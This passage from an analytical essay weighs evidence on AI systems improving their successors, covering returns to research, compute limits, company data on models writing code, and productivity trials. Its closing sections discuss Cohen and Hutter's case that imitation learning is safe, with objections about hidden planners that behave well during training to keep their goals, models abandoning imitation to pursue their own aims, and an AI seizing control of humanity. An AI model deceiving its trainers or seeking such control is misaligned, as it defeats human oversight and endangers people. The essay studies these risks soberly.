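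Nobody can observe r directly. During steady growth, it is roughly the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model of the same ability takes less compute to train. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and these give very different answers if research effort still triples each year:

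| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Prediction training, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Prediction training, another estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, another estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too, since estimates of staff growth range from doubling to tripling each year. If effort only doubled each year, the middle row would give 1.6. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, but these numbers are also compatible with the opposite conclusion.

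### Whether research runs out of compute

AI researchers need chips to run experiments, as well as ideas. If AI systems did all the thinking a thousand times faster while the number of chips stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out when this would prevent an intelligence explosion from software improvements alone.

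Whether each improvement speeds up the next depends on how well research labor can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more labor can make up for missing compute, perhaps through better-chosen and better-designed experiments. When σ is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping. Suppose the two inputs carry equal weight and compute is fixed. With σ at 0.5, ten times the labor multiplies research output by 1.8, and a thousand times the labor multiplies it by 2.0. With σ at 2.58, the same increases in labor multiply output by 4.6 and about 330.

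If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is that r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if algorithms would improve explosively even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find fairly implausible.

The first estimate of σ was based on how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should shift strongly toward compute. Using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, this method gave 2.58. A second version measured compute by the number of experiments near full scale that it could run. Leading models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even as compute got cheaper. This version gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor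 achieves nothing without extra experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed. A later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, put experiments at 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, nine times the share of final training runs. The two sources may define experiments differently, but the gap between their figures shows that outsiders know little about this ratio.

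In reply to the compute objection, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. Whitfill and Wu answer in their second version that better algorithms also make the latest model more capable for the same compute, so a full-scale experiment on that model still uses as many chips as before. Eth and Davidson's reply works if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed difficulty, but not if they always have to test at the scale of the latest model.

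Researchers could also get around this limit by running smaller experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed factor like this speeds up research once and doesn't change whether it accelerates. But AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating would keep increasing the factor. Ji and Ding's agent, which judged edits more accurately when it could consult past experiments, is a small step in that direction. Eth and Davidson also consider the delay from full training runs, which take months, and think workarounds are possible.

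Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model a wider loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for compute and data, and these improve the AI. This loop could continue where a software-only loop would stall, but building a data center takes much longer than editing a training script.

### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithmic improvements may only be useful together with more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found faster algorithmic progress for large models than for small ones. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

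C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. In such a world, an AI system that found brilliant algorithms would have to wait for the chips to use them.

One reply is that researchers have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for different algorithms, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent. Past data can't show how well that search would go, because leading companies have never had to rely on it.

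### The present strength of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues combine the parts of the loop into one condition. Progress keeps accelerating without more outside inputs if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Here r is the return to research, which they set at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. Each point would therefore have to make research about 1/6.5, or 15 percent, more productive.

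They estimate that the real figure is at most about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 percent per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6, which corresponds roughly to k in the simple model. With k at 0.6, an initial gain of 10 percent would grow to about 25 percent in total.

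Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because it relies on engineers' own judgment. It also applies only to labor. One estimate they cite puts salaries at a third of research costs. If that is right, making labor four times as productive raises total research output by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If r were 2.1, as in the last row of the table, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, and a true gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it. So the conclusion that feedback is currently too weak depends on r, which nobody knows well. The 9 percent is also an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of capability on research to keep rising, so the latest models may have a larger effect. In METR's note, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as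 very loose and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

One experiment suggests that running AI research agents for longer doesn't yet help much. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small GPT model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1 percent speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of this time went into ideas that failed. It then had agents based on six AI models start from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend.

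Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. This is consistent with agents quickly finding the easy improvements and then struggling to find the rest. People had already made dozens of improvements to the script, so few easy ones may have remained, but the same would be true of the training code at a leading AI company.

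Even if the condition held, progress might accelerate only in some areas. AI systems could become much better at tuning training code, where a program can score the result, while improving less at work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

### When self-revision levels off

Agents that rewrite their scaffolds have a more specific limit. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) point out that if a quality score can't go above B and an agent starts at V₀, its later gains can't total more than B − V₀. If the agent improves every round, the gains must eventually shrink toward zero. By their criterion, self-revision levels off unless the set of changes the agent can reach keeps growing, and even growth isn't enough if the gains keep shrinking.

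An agent might become able to check more edits without any change to its model. For example, it could write a tool that runs each test in isolation. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, however, that every model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. Under this assumption, rewriting the scaffold can bring an agent closer to the ceiling, but only changing the model can raise it. Choosing the best answer from several agents doesn't raise it either, because the result is never better than the best agent could reach.

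The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because gains on any score with a maximum must eventually shrink. A system that goes from 98 to 99 percent on a benchmark may have become far more capable than the score can show. The substantive claim, that a fixed model has a ceiling low enough to matter, is an assumption that the theorem doesn't prove.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had two Claude models make up to four attempts at each of 55 real software bugs. The average gain in the best score so far shrank with each further attempt, from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But bugs already solved counted as zero gain, and the unsolved ones were harder, so the averages would probably have fallen even without a ceiling on improvement.

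They also examined 401 sessions in which developers worked with AI. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one saved change, developers changed less code as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may just be how people edit software. To distinguish between the explanations, they propose giving one fixed model increasingly powerful scaffolds and measuring whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before. They haven't run this experiment.

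The criterion is still useful for comparing the systems in earlier sections. The Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by what its first model can do, however many tools it writes, but later models in the Codex loop can surpass the first model's limits. Whether those limits keep rising fast enough depends on the returns to research and on compute.

### Compilers, science and the bootstrap fallacy

Skeptics argued against self-sustaining improvement before coding agents existed. In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the writer Ted Chiang used the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose someone writes a compiler that produces unusually fast programs, but has to translate it with an old compiler that produces slow ones. The new compiler will itself run slowly at first. It will run faster after it translates its own source code, but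 translating that code again will produce the same program, so the improvement stops after one step.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a similar case. A supercompiler, which rewrites programs to make them faster, might speed itself up by 20 percent the first time it processes its own code and 3 percent the second. After a few more rounds, it would stop getting faster.

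Both examples count against Premise 5 because they show that a program can be applied to itself without getting any better at finding improvements. A compiler that compiles itself becomes faster but still makes the same translations. Similarly, Gemini's faster kernel speeds up training without making the model better at finding ways to improve it. The argument doesn't directly apply to a system that also retrains, since a new model may propose edits that the old one would never have made. But retraining doesn't guarantee this, and several of the training loops in earlier sections leveled off after a few rounds.

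Yampolskiy also mentions the "bootstrap fallacy", critics' name for the belief that someone could build an AI that improves itself indefinitely. He reports that critics use it to explain why researchers had never achieved sustained self-improvement. This is another objection to Premise 5, and it applies whether or not a system retrains. But it relies mostly on past failure, and in 2015 no program could write useful code for its own successor. Since then, several systems have improved themselves for a number of rounds, though none has kept doing so without leveling off or needing new outside resources.

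He describes a separate objection to Premises 1 and 2, that a machine would need greater-than-human ability to start the process at all. The objection is considerably weaker now that code models, which learned their initial skills from human programmers, have made useful changes to training software.

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that self-improving systems already exist and that their progress isn't explosive. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, which help scientists make further discoveries. The number of scientists has also grown enormously. Yet in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear, because each field gets harder as it advances and new bottlenecks appear. Research cited by Cunningham and colleagues supports part of this argument, finding that steady technological growth in industries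 from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Chollet's argument also challenges Premise 5, and it applies to systems that retrain because it concerns the whole research process, not just a fixed program. Its weakness is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A steady rise on Epoch's index corresponds to an exponential fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability. The comparison with science also assumes that progress will continue to have little effect on the number of researchers. A better microscope helps biologists but doesn't produce more of them. If AI systems could do the research, more efficient software would let the same chips run more of them, and Chollet's historical examples include nothing comparable.

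## What happens at companies whose models write their code

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their own models for much of the programming behind later models, so their records offer some evidence of how the feedback works outside small experiments. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025.

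The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure only who wrote the lines. If a researcher chooses an experiment and Claude writes the 500 lines it needs, all 500 count as Claude's, although the choice may have mattered more. The share would also rise if agents wrote thousands of lines that nobody needed.

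The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of those lines, the remaining 20 percent would be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers there probably don't type more than they used to. More likely, the remainder includes code from Claude that the company can't trace and files that ordinary programs generate, both of which Anthropic mentions.

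Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold growth in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the code is for work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had long put off this work, so the fixes were probably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

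### How much research the extra code is worth

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Let M be the growth in code output and β the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the rest of their output stays the same, a standard economic model puts the growth in what they produce overall at

U = M^β

With M at 8 and β at one half, U is about 2.8. This result hardly depends on how useful extra code is without more of everything else. If it is of little use, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding enormously more productive for them to reach eight times the output, and they have much more time for other work. If extra code is very useful, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to reach the same total.

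A bigger worry is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. The trial compared only ten developers, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa then gets a gain of around 2, using a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code. His best guess is about 2.5, but he stresses that this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

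Making researchers 2.5 times as productive doesn't make research 2.5 times as fast, because they also need computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, a 2.5-fold gain in labor speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. This fits what Anthropic wrote in April 2026, when it released details of its model Mythos Preview. It said AI's effect was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering, not research judgment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but still not twice as fast.

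The same rule makes the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff look too high. The figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced on the same projects without AI. Under the rule, a fourfold gain in labor would speed up research by a factor of 2.1, just past the doubling that Anthropic says it hasn't reached. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the poll's figure.

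METR (2026) had already considered an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. That objection also applies to the doubling threshold, since a 1.7-fold speedup in research is a large change for a company that plans a new model every few months.

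### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that is more relevant to the question than lines of code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved.

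Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. People still closely direct most of the work, even though Claude writes at least four-fifths of the company's merged code.

The striking rise in six months may reflect steady progress, which a threshold can make look sudden. If many tasks were near the top of level 3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude would have moved them all into level 4. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI judge work done by AI is risky.

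The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the work that Claude now leads once took 26 percent of everyone's time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with other work would increase that speedup, and the time people spend supervising would reduce it.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor.

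This last figure measures running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count the same as eight hours that lead to a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

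OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew significantly over the same period, so the increase doesn't show what the agents contributed.

OpenAI also claimed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This is closer to the Codex loop than any share of merged code is, because the work affected another model's weights. But the smaller model was not a successor, and Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document describing the models doesn't mention the contribution. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the post-training GPT-5.6 Sol did, or who planned it.

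### Tasks with a goal set in advance

Anthropic's most dramatic figures come from tasks that a program can score. The company gives every new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

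Because the test stays the same, its results are good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work. But the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so, as Anthropic warns, the result doesn't mean that Claude can make the company's real training 52 times as fast. AlphaEvolve's better kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave Claude more freedom, asking a team of Claude agents how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The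 agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Choosing the next step in research is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged Opus 4.5's idea better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64 percent of the time.

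These were all moments when the person had gone wrong. At another 127 moments, when the person's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. The usefulness of Claude's judgment therefore depends on how often people go wrong. If they go wrong in one decision in ten and make strong choices in the other nine, Claude would have the better idea about 24 percent of the time. A researcher would gain from its suggestions only by recognizing which ones to take, which also requires judgment.

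### Timing developers with and without AI

Company figures rarely show what the same people would have done without AI, which a randomized trial can estimate. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

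The slowdown finding is out of date because those developers were using the tools of February to June 2025, before most programmers had agents that could work alone for hours. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still the main reason to distrust staff polls. But it doesn't show how far off those polls are, since developers who were wrong about a small effect wouldn't necessarily mistake a small gain for a fourfold one.

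METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

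Many people no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part in the trial, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. This can hide much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 8 with AI, and another five that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 150 hours to 50, a saving of 67 percent. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to the trial, researchers will see a saving of only 20 percent.

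METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk a slow task. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so their recorded hours are hard to interpret. The second trial therefore gives only weak evidence about the size of the gain, although METR thinks developers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026.

### More code than people can review

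*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 percent of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels. The average active developer submitted 44.3 that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Output per developer slightly more than doubled by this measure, a much smaller gain than one would expect just from seeing AI's share of the work go from almost nothing to almost all of it.

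AI accounts for only part of even the doubling. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Only a small part of this gain came at once, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers think these methods miss much of an effect that grows with use.

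The gain was 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study also worked on mature projects. It also matters for self-improvement, because a leading company's training system is likely to combine new experiments with much older software.

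The extra code put pressure on reviewers. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these are coarse measures that don't count defects nobody has noticed or show whether anyone at the company still understands the code well enough to change it safely.

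*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the open-source projects of 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific users may account for it. The review rate fell below 30 percent among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

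Anthropic has run into the same limit and calls human review a new bottleneck. It now has Claude read every proposed change before merging. In a test on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. The original engineers had missed all of those bugs, so Claude is a useful addition to human review. But if it replaced human review, it would let through the other two-thirds, and it may well share blind spots with the version of Claude that wrote the code.

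### Research questions without a score

Most of the evidence so far concerns programming or tasks with an agreed measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues studied how agents handle a research question when nobody has said what would count as an answer. They took the questions behind two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data.

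Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and full access to the web. They knew the question but not what the original researchers had found. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

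The engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote up their results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The failures were in judgment. Both agents began with sensible ideas, much like those in the original papers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

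AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never reconsidered their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research better than it can produce it, reinforcement learning could use those judgments as a reward. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognize good research or reject everything.

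Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold failed in much the same ways, so the scaffold is less likely to have caused the failures. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

It is unclear how much such failures matter for AI progress. Anthropic argues that ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up most of the work without being able to write a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much the development of leading models depends on open-ended research. Even incremental work involves some, because someone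 has to decide which of many promising small experiments to repeat at large scale.

### Where the company figures and the independent studies disagree

The widest disagreement is about speed. Anthropic's researchers put their gain at fourfold, while He and colleagues estimate 1.46-fold. Even the favorable end of METR's interval for returning developers is only 38 percent less time, or 1.6 times the speed. Part of the difference could be real, because Anthropic's staff were judging a newer model and know unusually well how to use it. But Anthropic itself says research isn't yet going twice as fast, which is much closer to the outside estimates than to its researchers' poll.

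Anthropic, OpenAI, and Kirgis and colleagues all describe agents that handle most of the engineering while people make the important choices, but they differ on how soon that will change. Anthropic treats Claude's improving suggestions as an early sign that research judgment may develop like other abilities. The two failed papers are a reason to doubt this, though they can't show a trend.

The record supports Premise 1 most strongly, at least for models with post-training, since companies wouldn't keep merging code that mostly didn't work. It also supports Premise 3, because merged code stays in the codebase, where later engineers and agents build on it. The evidence for Premise 4 is mixed. Automatic checks work well when the goal is a faster program, but human review is becoming less thorough, and nobody has shown that AI reviewers can take over the harder judgments.

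The figures provide little evidence about Premise 5. They show that AI does a growing share of the work and probably makes it faster, but that share would grow if models improved for any reason, including more chips. To test the premise, researchers would have to measure how much of each model's improvement was due to the previous model's help, and whether that amount is rising. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking, among other things, how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research spending goes to capital rather than people. Kwa's estimate could use the data on researchers' time directly. If Anthropic's researchers now spend a sixth of their time coding instead of half, AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, compared with 8 times if they still spend half.

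## Whether the safety of imitating humans carries over to what the imitator writes

As AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors, it matters how dangerous those systems are. One reason for optimism is that a next-token predictor learns by imitating people, and an accurate imitation of a person should be about as dangerous as that person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to human extinction:

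1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

A critic on an online forum objected that nobody has ever had such power, so we don't know what people would do with it. Some would probably use it to rule everyone else. Another participant replied that there would be many imitators and none would become all-powerful overnight. Even a tyrant needs people to rule, which supports the second step. But this defense addresses only the risk of extinction, and an imitator could do a lot of harm short of that.

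An earlier forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposed recording what groups of people see and type as they work at a keyboard. Developers would train an imitator on the records, freeze it and run many copies at high speed, which might be enough to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. One commenter doubted that the imitators would arrive in time, arguing that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is harder to build than an AI capable enough to be dangerous.

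### Planners inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the network pursuing its own goal. They trace one to a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky that a system able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. That ability might then identify controlling humanity as the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine only outputs a plan. If the imitator simulates an engineer ordering computers, the routine works out which emails she would send, but the objection doesn't show that any part of the imitator would send them.

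This reply is weaker for a coding agent, because the scaffold does run the commands the model writes. The case for the agent's safety then depends more on another of their replies, that predicting people only requires planning as people do, competently but a bit lazily.

David Krueger argued in 2019 that "do this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do this as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might adopt the first. Cohen and Hutter answer that the training data rule out that explanation, because nobody in the data has ever taken over the world to make sure they finish a task. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger called a similar reply very good. But he imagined that a neural network, learning in stages, could learn to plan before it learned the limits people place on their plans, and might be dangerous in the meantime.

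A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues describes a planning system that behaves well during training so that training won't change its goals. Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove such a planner, because its only useful function during training is to approve the imitation every time, which a constant could do equally well. They are less confident in this reply because it depends on how the network is built.

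They also discuss a 2022 work of fiction by Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would write a story without a working plan. This reply doesn't carry over to code, because a working script for training a powerful AI, unlike a story about training one, does the training when someone runs it.

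### A careful engineer and a dangerous program

An engineer who wants a network to predict text might write this line in its training script:

```
loss = cross_entropy(model(text), next_tokens)
```

If she wants the network to choose actions that earn a reward, she might write this instead:

```
loss = -(reward * log_prob).mean()
```

An imitator that writes whichever line the programmer would have written is equally faithful in both cases. But the reward version trains by reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter contrast the small risk from imitators with the risk from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. Developers train those agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. So even if Cohen and Hutter's argument is right, a safe imitator could write a dangerous system. The third step of the argument fails for the finished program because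 some engineers are trying to build a very powerful AI.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves that if an event would be unlikely with a person acting throughout, its probability is also limited when a good imitator acts instead, and the imitator needs the person's help less and less often. The theorem does not guarantee that the imitator is safer than the person. If an engineer releases something seriously dangerous in one project out of 10,000, and the errors are independent, her risk over a career of 50 projects is 0.5 percent. An imitator with the same error rate that completes 10,000 projects has a 63 percent chance of at least one such release.

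The engineer's care would reduce this risk. She might test the system, investigate a strange result or ask a colleague before releasing it. If these habits caught nine out of ten dangerous systems that would otherwise have been released, the risk over 10,000 projects would fall to about 10 percent. A faithful imitation would have the same habits, though a model trained mainly on finished code may not have learned them. Neither the engineer nor her imitation can tell from a trained network's weights whether it is dangerous, so if no available test reveals the danger, taking more care over the script won't reveal it either.

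In one version of the *Just Imitate Humans?* proposal, the imitator hands over to a real person when it is unsure. A commenter asked how this would work for programming, since the person would have to read a half-finished program and work out what it was meant to do. Even a perfect imitator would work like a programmer who forgets everything between steps and relies only on notes. The proposal's author agreed, but pointed out that one step could be a large chunk of well-commented code.

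Current coding agents aren't pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model, using a penalty that grows as the agent's probabilities move away from the base model's. The paper shows that such a penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent when it keeps the agent close to a prediction of a trusted person's behavior rather than to the person's actual behavior.

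A simple calculation suggests part of the reason. If the base model gives some behavior probability p, making that behavior certain costs a penalty of at least

ln(1 / p)

The penalty for a behavior that has probability p is −ln p, which is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance and 20.7 for a one-in-a-billion chance. The second behavior is a million times rarer, but its penalty is only three times as high, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. If a person would never do something, p is zero and the penalty is infinite. But a predictor that has seen only a limited number of examples can't be certain that the person would never do it.

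### Imitating an optimizer or optimizing to imitate

Participants in another forum exchange discussed how imitation relates to optimization, the search for actions that achieve a goal. A model may optimize because it imitates people who do, as when it continues an engineer's search for a bug. Or the network may contain a planner that produces whatever the engineer would write because this serves the planner's own goal. The second case is more worrying, since the planner might stop imitating once something else served its goal better.

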